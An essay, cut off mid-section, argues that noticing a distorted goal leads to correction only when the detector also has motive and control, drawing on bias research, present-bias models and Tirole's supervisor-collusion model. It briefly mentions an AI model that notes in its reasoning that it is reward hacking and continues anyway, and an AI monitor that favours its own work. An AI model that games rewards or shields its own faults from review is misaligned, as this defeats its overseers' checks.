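# Detection without correction: why noticing a distorted goal helps only when motive and control are present

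## What correction requires beyond noticing

People, organisations and AI systems sometimes recognise that they are pursuing the wrong goal but pursue it anyway. Psychologists have studied this in individuals for more than thirty years, usually as a question about bias, and their work explains a good deal about why people can notice a fault without fixing it.

Most adults know that $19.99 is practically the same price as $20.00, but the lower price still feels like a better deal. Santos and Gendler (2014), in *Knowing is Half the Battle*, add that learning about this effect, which psychologists call left-digit anchoring, doesn't change the feeling. A shopper who means to buy only what the household needs might see a $19.99 lamp, recognise the trick, and buy the lamp anyway.

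The shopper meant to spend money on necessities, but the purchase served another aim, getting something that felt like a bargain. A *goal distortion* is a drift of this kind, from the aim a person, organisation or AI system is supposed to serve to the aim its behaviour serves. *Detection* means recognising that a goal distortion is present or about to occur, and the *detector* is the person, team, process or model that recognises it, in this case the shopper. The detector has a *motive* when it would be better off, by its own standards or rewards, if someone reported or corrected the distortion. It has *control* when it is able and permitted to change or stop the behaviour. A junior accountant may know which entry to change but have no authority to change it. *Correction* is a change that removes or prevents the distortion, so even an accurate report of the distortion is not a correction.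 An AI model also corrects nothing when it writes in its reasoning that it is reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend) and then does it anyway.

### Wilson and Brekke's four conditions

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what must be true before a person can undo an unwanted influence on a judgment. They called such influence mental contamination: mental processing, unconscious or uncontrollable, that produces judgments, emotions or behaviour the person does not want. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, restate the conditions:

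1. The person is aware that the bias has occurred.
2. The person is motivated to correct it.
3. The person knows its direction and its size.
4. The person has enough control over the response to make the adjustment.

*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) describes the case of Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews Mr. Jones, a young African-American attorney, and immediately dislikes him. She decides that her impression is accurate and argues at a partners' meeting against hiring him. She also wonders whether his race influenced her.

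Without awareness, Ms. Green would never question her impression. People usually don't see how their impressions formed, and experience may not help. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, a paper in economic theory, models a person who ignores information that seems irrelevant under a mistaken view of the world, and derives the conditions under which the mistake can last indefinitely. If Ms. Green believes she is a good judge of lawyers, she has no reason to look up how the candidates she rejected did elsewhere.

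Now suppose Ms. Green does suspect herself but lacks the motive to act on it. Reopening the question would mean telling her partners that she may have argued from prejudice, and the firm has other candidates, so she lets it go. Motive matters even for trivial laboratory slips. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* notes that people usually have little motivation to adapt when an error is irrelevant to them, and reports inconsistent findings on whether people adjust more after errors they have noticed. In *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, Schmader, Dennehy and Baron (2022) classify bias by what is missing. They call the bias implicit if Ms. Green wants to be fair but lacks awareness or the ability to regulate her response, and explicit if she has no motivation to counteract it, even though her treatment of Mr. Jones is the same.

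People tend to forget the condition about direction and size. Say Ms. Green gave Mr. Jones 4 out of 10. If his race lowered the score by one point, the fair score is 5; if it lowered the score by four, the fair score is 8. She can't tell which from her own experience of the interview. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates shifted towards that number. A participant who knew about this effect would still not know how far to move the answer back.

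Warnings should therefore produce errors in both directions, and they do. In a 1994 review that Econlib (2010) reprinted in part, Wilson and Brekke reported that awareness removed the bias in some studies, while in others people corrected too little, too much, or not at all. Priming experiments show how people can correct too much. When the idea of kindness is fresh in people's minds, they tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Once they realise that something arbitrary put the idea there, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without priming. *Reactance to Transgressors* attributes such overcorrection to the difficulty of estimating how large a bias is.

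The Econlib post suggests that an economist might take a mixture of under- and overcorrection as evidence for human rationality. This has some merit, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average over many people. But Mr. Jones gets only one interview, so an error in it isn't offset by errors in others.

Correction also requires control, and Ms. Green may find that her dislike stays whatever she tells herself, much as the $19.99 price still feels cheap. *Metacognitive Myopia*, a review of how people check the quality of their own reasoning, separates monitoring from control and argues that people's lack of voluntary command over their mental actions severely restricts control. She may also be out of time if the partners have voted before the doubt occurs to her. Even if the dislike stays, though, she can change her decision without changing her impression. She could abstain,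 or ask a colleague to assess a written work sample with the name removed.

Writers in other fields have arrived at similar lists, probably in part by drawing on earlier ones. Schmader and colleagues name motivation, awareness and the ability to regulate one's response. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* gives doctors a sequence of steps: know the common biases, detect the one at work, decide to intervene, apply the remedy successfully, and avoid becoming paralysed. Neither list separately includes knowing the size of the bias. That omission is reasonable for some faults. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early can order another test without working out how biased the first judgment was, and stopping a behaviour altogether doesn't require estimating how far it had drifted.

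### The G.I. Joe fallacy

*G.I. Joe*, an American television cartoon of the 1980s, ended with a short public-service lesson and the line "And knowing is half the battle." Santos and Gendler used the term "G.I. Joe fallacy" for the mistaken belief that knowing about a bias gets a person most of the way, or even half of the way, to overcoming it. Ariella Kristal and Laurie Santos returned to the idea in a 2021 paper. In *Cognitive Biases*, a short teaching video, Santos also applies the name to the tendency of biases to persist when people should know better, which is a fact about behaviour rather than a belief about how behaviour changes.

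Schmader and colleagues cite a 2017 McKinsey estimate that companies spend $8 billion a year on antibias training, and they observe that many of these courses rest on the assumption that people need only become aware of a bias to overcome it. In a field study they describe, employees of a large professional services firm finished such a course with more awareness and better intentions, but behaved no differently. Laboratory experiments by Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, point the same way. People let sources labelled as no better than a coin toss sway their choices, and could report afterwards that this had happened.

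The decision theorists Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa hold that awareness is the best protection against all psychological traps. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* quotes them alongside writers who think that decision makers may not recognise their own fallibility until something confronts them with it personally. But Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa add that even people who cannot eradicate a distortion can build tests and disciplines into the way they make decisions. Those tests and disciplines are a form of control, and it seems fair to say that the argument depends mostly on them. Santos and Gendler suggest similar ways of governing behaviour, namely choosing one's situations, forming habits and regulating emotion. A shopper who stays out of the lamp department, for example, does not have to resist the effect of a price tag.

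### The chain as a product

"Half the battle" suggests addition, as if knowledge brought in fifty points and effort the other fifty. In Wilson and Brekke's model each condition is necessary, so the parts behave like factors in a multiplication, and a zero anywhere gives zero. For a detector who acts alone, the chance of correction is

P(correction) = P(detected) × P(motive, given detection) × P(control, given detection and motive)

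Some corrections require knowing the direction and size of the distortion, and we include this knowledge in the ability to change the behaviour. The formula also optimistically assumes that an agent that notices the distortion and has both motive and control will try to correct it and succeed.

In an illustrative case, detectors notice 900 of 1,000 goal distortions. They have a motive to see the fault corrected in 450 of those cases, and in 135 of the 450 they also have control. The chance of correction is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135. Of the 865 faults that go uncorrected, 765 were noticed.

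| Change | Detection | Motive | Control | Chance of correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| Better detection | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1485 |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Control doubled | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Better detection, weaker motive | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.134 |

When the chance of correction is the product of detection (0.9), motive (0.5) and control (0.3), raising detection to 0.99 eliminates nine-tenths of the misses but adds only 0.0135 to that chance. Doubling control doubles it. An increase in one factor is multiplied by the other two, so the same increase helps most when applied to the smallest factor. An increase in detection is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and an increase in control by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

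Improving detection can still be worthwhile, depending on how good it already is. If detectors catch only one fault in ten, the same motive and control give a 0.015 chance of correction, and raising the detection rate to 0.9 multiplies that chance by nine.

The familiar rule for multiplying probabilities applies only to independent events, and motive and detection are not independent, so the formula uses conditional probabilities. The 0.5 is the share of detectors with a motive among the cases where detection has happened, and the 0.3 is the share with control among the cases that have passed both earlier steps. The product is the share of cases that pass every step, whether or not the factors influence one another. In practice, people make the mistake of using the general rates instead. For example, 80 per cent of a company's staff might want an inflated sales figure corrected, while the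 only staff who can see that it is inflated are the sales team, whose bonuses depend on it. If only 20 per cent of the sales team want it corrected, using 0.8 in the formula would overstate the chance of correction by a factor of four.

Conditioning also matters because an effort to improve one factor can damage the next. Fortune (2016) described an experiment in which managers who heard that many people stereotype became less willing to work with women. Melissa Thomas-Hunt, one of the researchers, attributes this to people allowing themselves to stay biased when they learn that everybody is. Even a small drop in motive can outweigh a gain in detection. In the last row of the table, a campaign raises detection to 0.99 but lowers motive from 0.5 to 0.45, and correction becomes slightly rarer than before.

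### How much the word "only" can bear

Noticing a goal distortion leads to its correction *only if* the detector, or someone the detector can inform, has both a motive to correct it and control over the behaviour. Motive and control are necessary for this but not sufficient, as Ms. Green's difficulty with size shows. Nor does every correction have to begin with noticing. Stafford, Holroyd and Scaife, who train judges and others to deal with bias, list remedies such as removing the information that activates a bias. A firm that strips names from applications prevents some distortions that nobody would have spotted.

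A sprinkler can detect heat and put out a fire without a motive of its own because the person who installed it had one, and connected the detection to the control years earlier. A commitment device, a restriction a person accepts now to bind their later choices, also relies on an earlier motive. For example, a shopper might leave their credit card at home in the morning, when their motive to limit spending is stronger than it will be in the afternoon.

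A more serious worry is that "motive" could stretch to cover anything that precedes a correction, which would make the thesis true by definition. Schmader and colleagues discuss social norms that bypass the need for individual motivation, but by the definition above, a norm that makes a prejudiced remark embarrassing does supply a motive, namely avoiding embarrassment. To avoid this circularity, the motive has to be identified beforehand, from what the detector stands to gain or lose, and not inferred from the outcome. The thesis then makes the falsifiable prediction that, among detectors who are equally aware of a fault and equally able to fix it, those with nothing to gain should fix it less often.

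Deterrence puts pressure on the thesis from another side, because the mere prospect of detection can prevent a distortion before anyone has noticed anything. A clerk who expects an audit may never pad the expenses. But the clerk has full control over the padding, and the audit provides the motive, so both conditions hold in the clerk. They also have to hold, at least in the clerk's opinion, further along. Suppose padding would gain $1,000 and the penalty is $10,000. With a detection chance of 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance that anyone acts on what the auditor finds, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $450. Perfect detection would raise it to $500. A clerk who cares only about money, and who knows these odds, pads the expenses either way. (A clerk who wrongly believes that auditors' reports have consequences will behave, for as long as the belief lasts.)

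Someone who notices a distorted goal but lacks the power to correct it most commonly tells someone else. Detection and control often sit with different people because, as Stafford and colleagues note, it is easier to identify other people's biases than one's own. Ms. Green's colleague can more easily notice a pattern in her interviews than she can, but has less control over how she votes. The colleague therefore has to tell her or the managing partner, and that step can fail.

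The earlier detector, with a detection chance of 0.9 and a motive of 0.5, could report the fault to a manager instead of attempting a correction alone. Suppose the manager receives and believes the report with probability 0.8, then wants to correct the fault with probability 0.6, then has control with probability 0.9. The chance of correction is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.19. This is higher than the 0.135 chance when the detector acts alone, because the manager's greater control more than makes up for the losses in passing the message on. If the manager has no control either and must persuade a director, to whom the same three probabilities apply, the chance falls to about 0.09, which is lower than if the detector had acted alone. Each further relay multiplies the chance by 0.48, so a long reporting line can make correction unlikely even when everyone along it is fairly conscientious.

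Parallel reports raise the chance of correction. If the detector tells two managers, each with control and each as likely to act as the manager in the original example, the overall chance that at least one makes the correction is about 0.30. Unlike the calculation for the chain, this figure assumes that the managers decide independently, which they may well not do if they share a boss or a bonus scheme, or regularly have lunch together.

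## Why people who know their own distortion often still act on it

Some people avoid learning anything that would oblige them to act. Others know where they are going wrong and often carry on anyway, even though they have no manager to convince and no report that could get lost. Their reasons for carrying on differ between errors of judgment, which nobody wants to make, and temptations, which people want to give in to at the time.

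### How much people notice

People have some awareness of their own biases, according to *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists often presume that biases operate outside awareness, but few have tested this directly. In the paper's two studies, 727 participants did tasks that each induced one of 11 well-known biases, such as anchoring, then reported whether and how they thought the bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, these reports correlated with the biases' actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants came close to perfect awareness.

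Correlations of that size mean that the reports account for roughly 9 to 20 per cent of the variation in influence, so people know something about their own biases but miss a good deal. They also gave these reports afterwards, when asked. Someone who can say later that a price tag swayed them may not have been thinking about it at the till.

Other evidence seems to conflict with this. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) replicated the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see themselves as less susceptible to bias than others, in three preregistered experiments with 969 people in total. Both findings can be true, because reported and actual bias can correlate even when people underestimate how biased they are. Suppose three biases shift someone's answers by 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and the person reports shifts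 of 2, 4 and 6 per cent. The correlation is perfect, but each reported shift is a fifth of the actual one. This person would know which bias to worry about most but would still correct far too little.

### Warnings and prizes

Wilson and colleagues asked 408 students, none of whom claimed to know much about the subject, how many physicians the local phone book listed. The control group's guesses averaged 219. The other students first received a high, irrelevant ID number and said whether the number of physicians was above or below it. Most also read a warning that a number in one's head can influence later answers, and a request not to let this happen.

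Some of the warnings said which way large numbers push estimates. Students who were correctly told, before they made the comparison, that large numbers push estimates up gave average guesses between 487 and 539, depending on the wording and timing. Students who were falsely told the opposite guessed 641 on average. So students seem to have corrected in whichever direction the warning implied, but not by enough, and every group that had seen the ID number guessed significantly higher than the control group. One group guessed 745 on average before reading any warning, and then had a chance to revise. These students lowered their answers but stayed significantly above the control group.

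The students also rated how much the ID number had influenced them and how much it would influence other people, on a scale where 5 meant no effect. The average ratings were 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for others. Those who reported no effect on themselves had guessed 365, two-thirds more than the control group. The warnings had persuaded students that people in general are susceptible to anchoring, but had been much less effective at persuading them that they were susceptible themselves.

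Nobody in that experiment stood to gain from being accurate, so a lack of motive could explain the result. In a companion experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues promised dinner for two to whoever answered a particular question best. For half the students, this was the question about physicians, and for the other half, it was about varieties of rice. The irrelevant number raised estimates of physicians just as much in both halves. The prize did change how the students judged themselves. Those competing on the physician question thought the number had influenced them less than it influenced others, while those competing on rice thought it had influenced them more. This result is weak because only about twenty students gave these ratings, but it counts against the idea that motivated people watch themselves more closely.

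In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with 1,236 students in Nairobi. They offered about half of them a bonus of 13,000 Kenyan shillings for a correct answer, more than the median participant earned in a month. The rest could earn a hundredth of that. In the anchoring task, each student used digits from their phone number and birth year to generate a number close to either 20 or 80, then estimated a quantity such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

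The larger bonus made students spend about 24 per cent longer on the anchoring questions, and about 40 per cent longer across all the tasks, but it did not reduce anchoring. At either level of pay, each extra point on the arbitrary number added about half a point to the estimate, so students who started from 80 guessed about 30 higher than students who started from 20. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics for forecasts. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by 25 per cent when pay rose from the standard bonus to the very high one.

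High pay did help with one type of question. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120, so the answer must be 5. On puzzles like this, the share of correct answers rose from about 38 to 48 per cent. Enke and colleagues suggest that harder problems require the right way of looking at them, which extra effort doesn't easily supply. People can also check their first answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, whereas someone who guesses that light takes 45 minutes to reach Jupiter can't tell by thinking longer whether the guess is too high or too low.

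### Knowing which way to correct

In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) proposed that such failures occur because people do adjust away from a number that an experimenter gives them, but often don't know which way to go. Many researchers had by then concluded that people don't deliberately adjust from such numbers. Someone guessing the number of hairs on a buffalo after considering the figure 500,000 might say 520,000. If they are then offered money for accuracy, they have no particular reason to move further up, and may come back down because they worry that they already went too far.

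Experimenters asked 179 students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, starting from a figure of 1,200 miles, and then to say whether their estimate was probably too high or too low. Among students who had to work out for themselves whether the true distance was above or below 1,200 miles, only 27 per cent thought they had adjusted too little. Among students who were told whether it was above or below, 51 per cent thought so.

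The main test combined this information with a reward. Simmons and colleagues gave 249 students ten questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, each with a starting figure that was too high or too low. Some students could win $100 for being the most accurate overall. Some received a statement of the correct direction ("greater than 1,200 miles"), while others had to judge it. For each question the researchers computed

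anchoring effect = (mean estimate from high anchor − mean estimate from low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring effect of 0 means the starting figure made no difference, and 1 means estimates moved one for one with it. If students given 3,500 miles guess 3,000, and students given 1,200 guess 1,500, the effect is 1,500 ÷ 2,300, or 0.65. On average, the effect was 0.51 when students had to judge the direction and 0.32 when they knew it. The chance of winning $100 reduced the effect on all ten questions among students who knew the direction, and made no reliable difference among those who didn't.

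In a further experiment, 127 students answered eight questions without a reward and then revised their answers for a chance to win a gift certificate. Half the questions used absurd anchors, for example asking whether the sitcom *Seinfeld* first aired before or after 2005, when the true date was 1989. With these anchors the students could be sure which way to adjust, and the reward moved their answers further from the anchor by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the anchor was plausible, such as 1995, the reward moved answers slightly back towards it. People who are motivated to correct a bias but don't know which way to adjust may therefore make it slightly worse.

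*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* disputes this account, reporting no evidence that people move in a single direction from an anchor. Even if Simmons and colleagues are right about the process, they gave their students unusually useful information. Knowing that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles rules out every shorter length. The students who read Wilson and colleagues' warnings knew only the direction of the bias and had to guess its size. People who suspect themselves of prejudice or vanity, as Ms. Green did, are nearly always in the same position as Wilson's students.

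### What successful training adds

Some training substantially reduces bias. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a 30-minute video and a computer game of about an hour in which the player investigates a mystery and makes judgments along the way. In each experiment, both explained three biases and suggested ways to counter them. The game also gave players practice questions and feedback on how biased their decisions had been. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered anchoring, the assumption that others think as one does, and judging probability by resemblance.

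Participants took tests of bias before training, immediately after it, and after 8 weeks in the first experiment and 12 weeks in the second. A separate test, scored out of 100, measured whether they could recognise each bias in a description of someone else's behaviour.

| Training | Fall in bias at once | Fall in bias at follow-up | Recognition before | Recognition straight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
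| Game, experiment 1 | 46% | 35% | 36 | 59 |
| Video, experiment 1 | 19% | 20% | 35 | 69 |
| Game, experiment 2 | 32% | 24% | 36 | 63 |
| Video, experiment 2 | 26% | 19% | 39 | 74 |

A single session of the game or the video had large effects. In the first experiment, the game reduced overall bias by 1.68 standard deviations immediately and 1.11 two months later, while the video reduced it by 0.69 and 0.66. Anchoring, which had persisted despite all of Wilson and colleagues' warnings, fell by 0.70 standard deviations after the game and 0.80 after the video, and most of the improvement remained three months later.

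In both experiments, people who watched the video became better at recognising bias than people who played the game, but the players' own bias fell further. In the second experiment, the players' advantage had become marginal after three months. These results suggest that recognising a bias is not what matters most in reducing it.

Morewedge and colleagues had no untreated group, so part of the improvement could have come from taking the same kind of test twice. *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) added one. Its 277 participants either took a five-minute break between the tests, watched the video, played the game, or watched another participant's game live on their own screen without being able to control it. The break group improved by 0.38 standard deviations of the individual changes, compared with 1.52 for those who watched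 the video, 1.86 for those who watched the game and 2.00 for those who played it. On anchoring, the break group didn't improve at all.

Again, the video produced the best recognition of biases, but the game reduced bias the most. Still, within each trained group, people who improved more at recognising biases also tended to reduce their own more, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.42. Recognition may have helped them, or people who paid more attention may have improved more at both.

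Morewedge and colleagues point to practice and personal feedback, which a warning doesn't provide, to explain the game's effect. Feedback does show people roughly how large their error is, which Wilson and Brekke's model treats as a separate requirement. However, the people who only watched received no feedback on their own judgments and did nearly as well as the players, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the content. The game taught people to try a different starting figure and to consider how common something is before judging a particular case. It also taught rules of logic and statistics, for instance that two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Someone who knows such a rule can use it to reach a better answer without estimating how far a bias has pushed their first one.

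These experiments also made correction easier because nobody taking the tests had a reason to prefer the biased answer, whereas a smoker has a reason to light the next cigarette. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that smokers, if anything, overestimate the health risks of smoking, and that calorie information doesn't necessarily lead people to eat better. Making the better choice cheaper can change behaviour more. In one study they describe, school cafeterias sold four times as much fresh fruit after halving its price.

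### When the wrong choice is pleasant now

Offered seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April, nearly everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April, most people would put it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use this example to introduce *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the simplest version of their model, a person at any moment maximises

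payoff now + β × (sum of all later payoffs)

where β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with β = 1 has no present bias. With β = ½, later payoffs count at half. In February the two jobs feel like 3.5 and 4 hours, so the earlier one is better. On 1 April the earlier job feels like the full 7 hours and the later one still like 4.

O'Donoghue and Rabin then ask whether knowing this about oneself helps. They compare people with the same β who differ only in how much present bias they expect to have in the future. An unaware person expects to have none from next week on, while a self-aware person knows they will be just as impatient next week as they are today.

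Suppose you have to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, and writing it means missing that week's film. The films get better each week, and their values to you are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever you write it, so the only difference is which film you miss. Someone without present bias writes the report in week 1 and misses the film worth 3.

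The unaware person compares a loss of 3 now with a loss of 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and decides to write the report next week. In week 2, the loss is 5, against 8 the week after, which feels like 4, so they wait again. In week 3, it is 8 against 13, which feels like 6.5, so they wait once more. Each time, they sincerely intend to write the report the following week. In week 4, they have no choice left and miss the best film, a loss of 13.

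The self-aware person reasons backwards from the end:

- In week 4 the report has to be written, at a cost of 13.
- In week 3 I would compare 8 now with 13 later, which feels like 6.5, and I would wait.
- In week 2, therefore, waiting really means waiting until week 4. That feels like 6.5, and writing the report now costs 5, so I would write it.
- In week 1, waiting means writing it in week 2, which feels like 2.5. Writing it now costs 3, so I wait.

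The self-aware person writes the report in week 2 and loses 5, which is worse than losing 3 but much better than losing 13. The improvement over 13 comes from awareness alone.

If you instead have a coupon for one film and can't afford any others, the same numbers become immediate rewards, and someone without present bias waits for the 13. In weeks 1 and 2 the unaware person also waits, because the 13 they expect to enjoy feels like 6.5, which beats 3 and 5. In week 3 they give in and take the 8.

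Reasoning backward now harms the self-aware person. They know that in week 3 they would take the 8, because the 13 a week later would feel like only 6.5. So in week 2, waiting would bring 8, not 13. That feels like 4, so they would take the 5. In week 1, waiting would bring only that 5, which feels like 2.5, so they take the 3. They end up with the worst film on the schedule even though they can see every step of this reasoning.

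| | Cost of the report | Value of the film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware | 13 (week 4) | 8 (week 3) |
| Self-aware | 5 (week 2) | 3 (week 1) |
| Binding choice made before week 1 | 3 (week 1) | 13 (week 4) |

The bottom row applies to anyone who can choose a date in advance and be unable to change it. Before week 1, all four payoffs are in the future, so they count at half their value, as 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 6.5. This keeps them in their true order, and the person picks the smallest cost or the largest reward. For the report, a person who waits until week 1 to commit will choose week 2, because a cost of 2.5 next week already looks better than a cost of 3 now. For the film, even a binding choice in week 1 would secure the 13.

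In week 1, a person has the motive to wait for the good film in week 4 but can't control what they will do in week 3. By week 3 they have the control but have lost the motive. Detection doesn't give them both at once. It only lets them predict in week 1 what they will do later and respond to that prediction, which helps when they should act sooner and hurts when they should wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this model a self-aware person never acts later than an unaware one. The self-aware person always does at least as well when costs are immediate, but can do worse when rewards are immediate. Even then, acting early sometimes saves them from a temptation with large delayed costs.

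A weak bias can be just as harmful as one that halves the value of future rewards. Suppose β = 0.9 and a reward starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a week, reaching about 612 in week 20. A self-aware person would take the 556 on offer in week 19, since 612 a week later feels like about 550. Expecting to do that, they would take the smaller reward in week 18, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so they take 100 in week 1. An unaware person keeps expecting to wait until the end, and so holds out until week 19 and gets 556.

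Self-aware people can also correct too much. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and Saturday is best. The unaware person puts it off until Sunday. The self-aware person foresees that on Saturday they would delay until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday.

The model is deliberately extreme, and O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are only partly self-aware. People pay for clinics and savings clubs that restrict them, which would make no sense if they expected to behave well anyway. But they also keep predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow.

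### Commitment devices

A commitment device lets people who have the motive now exert some control over a later moment when they will have lost it. In the model, only self-aware people want one. Unaware people turn down a binding contract, or see no point in it, because they expect to do the right thing without it. Awareness can therefore matter a great deal, because it leads people to accept the restriction.

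Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines and published the results in 2006 as *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a random 710 of them an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest and differed from an ordinary one only in this restriction, yet 202 people, or 28 per cent, opened one. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if some of them knew this about themselves.

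In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher contract with smokers, also in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit their own money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of those offered the contract signed up. Smokers in the offer group were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those in the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer changed nothing for those who declined it, the effect on those who signed was about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11), so the contract seems to work rather well for the few who sign it.

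Less demanding arrangements can attract people because they require nothing today. Morewedge and colleagues mention employees who agreed to put part of their future pay rises into retirement savings. Their contributions then rose substantially. When they agreed, both the sacrifice and the benefit lay in the future, as in the choice made before week 1.

Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) reports another Philippine experiment, in which people could sign up to save in regular instalments and set their own penalty for breaking the contract. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who signed defaulted. John's data best fit the explanation that people chose penalties too small to keep them saving. Those who seemed both present-biased and well aware of it were less likely to sign and less likely to default, perhaps because they could see the contract was too weak for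 them.

People who know they are biased but underestimate how much can agree to a penalty too small to change what they do. Suppose that making a deposit means giving up 10 units of enjoyment now for 14 later. A person who believes that their β is 0.7 values the 14 at 9.8 and expects to fall just short of making the deposit, so they agree to an immediate penalty of 1 for skipping it, which looks like more than enough. If their β is really 0.5, they value the 14 at only 7 when the day comes. Avoiding the penalty raises the value of depositing to 8, which is still less than the 10 they get from skipping. They skip the deposit and pay the penalty, which leaves them worse off than if they had never agreed to it. A penalty above 3 would have been enough to make them deposit.

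## When those who see a problem gain by leaving it alone

The savers who chose penalties too small to hold them to their goal did at least want to save. An auditor or a foreman may notice a fault but not want anyone to correct it, because the people responsible for it pay the auditor's fee or make the foreman's working day pleasant.

### A supervisor who can sell silence

The economist Jean Tirole modeled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; final version 1986). In his model, a principal wants a job done well, an agent does it, and a supervisor sees things about the agent's work that the principal can't. One of his examples is a manager, a foreman and a worker; another is a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

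Suppose a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and tells the factory owner how many were faulty. The owner has no other information about quality when setting the worker's pay, and the engineer can understate the number. As long as nobody can pay the engineer on the side, the owner can get an honest report by paying the engineer the same wage whatever the number. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faulty parts.

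Those pay cuts give the worker a reason to buy the engineer's silence. If an honest report would cost the worker 60, the worker would be willing to pay the engineer up to 60 to withhold it, and an engineer on a fixed wage would rather take the money. Tirole shows that secret payments make the engineer worthless to the owner in this example, so the owner would do better not to hire one. The owner could recover some of the information by tying the engineer's pay to a later sign of quality, such as customers' complaints.

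The reward need not be cash, and Tirole thinks it usually isn't. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly showed how hard it was to get information from foremen, who usually sided with their employees. (An AI monitor that favours its own work may need no reward at all.) Long relationships make such arrangements easier to maintain, which Tirole gives as a reason organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants around.

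Checks and rewards can restore honesty. Suppose that the supervisor has found a fault and cares only about the money they can expect to make. Let

- R be the reward for reporting the fault,
- p be the chance that somebody checks,
- F be the penalty if a check exposes the concealment, and
- B be the most that the overseen party can pay for silence.

Reporting brings the supervisor's wage plus R. Concealing brings the same wage plus B, minus an expected penalty of p × F. The wage drops out of the comparison, so the supervisor does at least as well by telling the truth when

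R + p × F ≥ B

If the chance of a check is 20 per cent and the penalty is 200, the expected penalty is 40. If the worker can pay the engineer 60, concealment is still worth 20 more to the engineer than an unrewarded report, so the reward must be at least 20. The owner could instead raise the chance of a check to 30 per cent or the penalty to 300. Either change would bring the expected penalty to 60 and make the reward unnecessary.

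Punishing faults more severely can make honest reports rarer. If the owner doubles the pay cut, an honest report costs the worker 120, so the worker will pay up to 120 to prevent one. With the same checks, the reward now has to be at least 80. The expected penalty also shrinks if someone higher up tends to waive it.

In the cases so far, the supervisor has already found the fault. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. An outsider might then think the supervisor is unable to detect faults and buy better monitoring tools, although the supervisor had no reason to use the old ones.

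### Pollution audits in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the incentives of real auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

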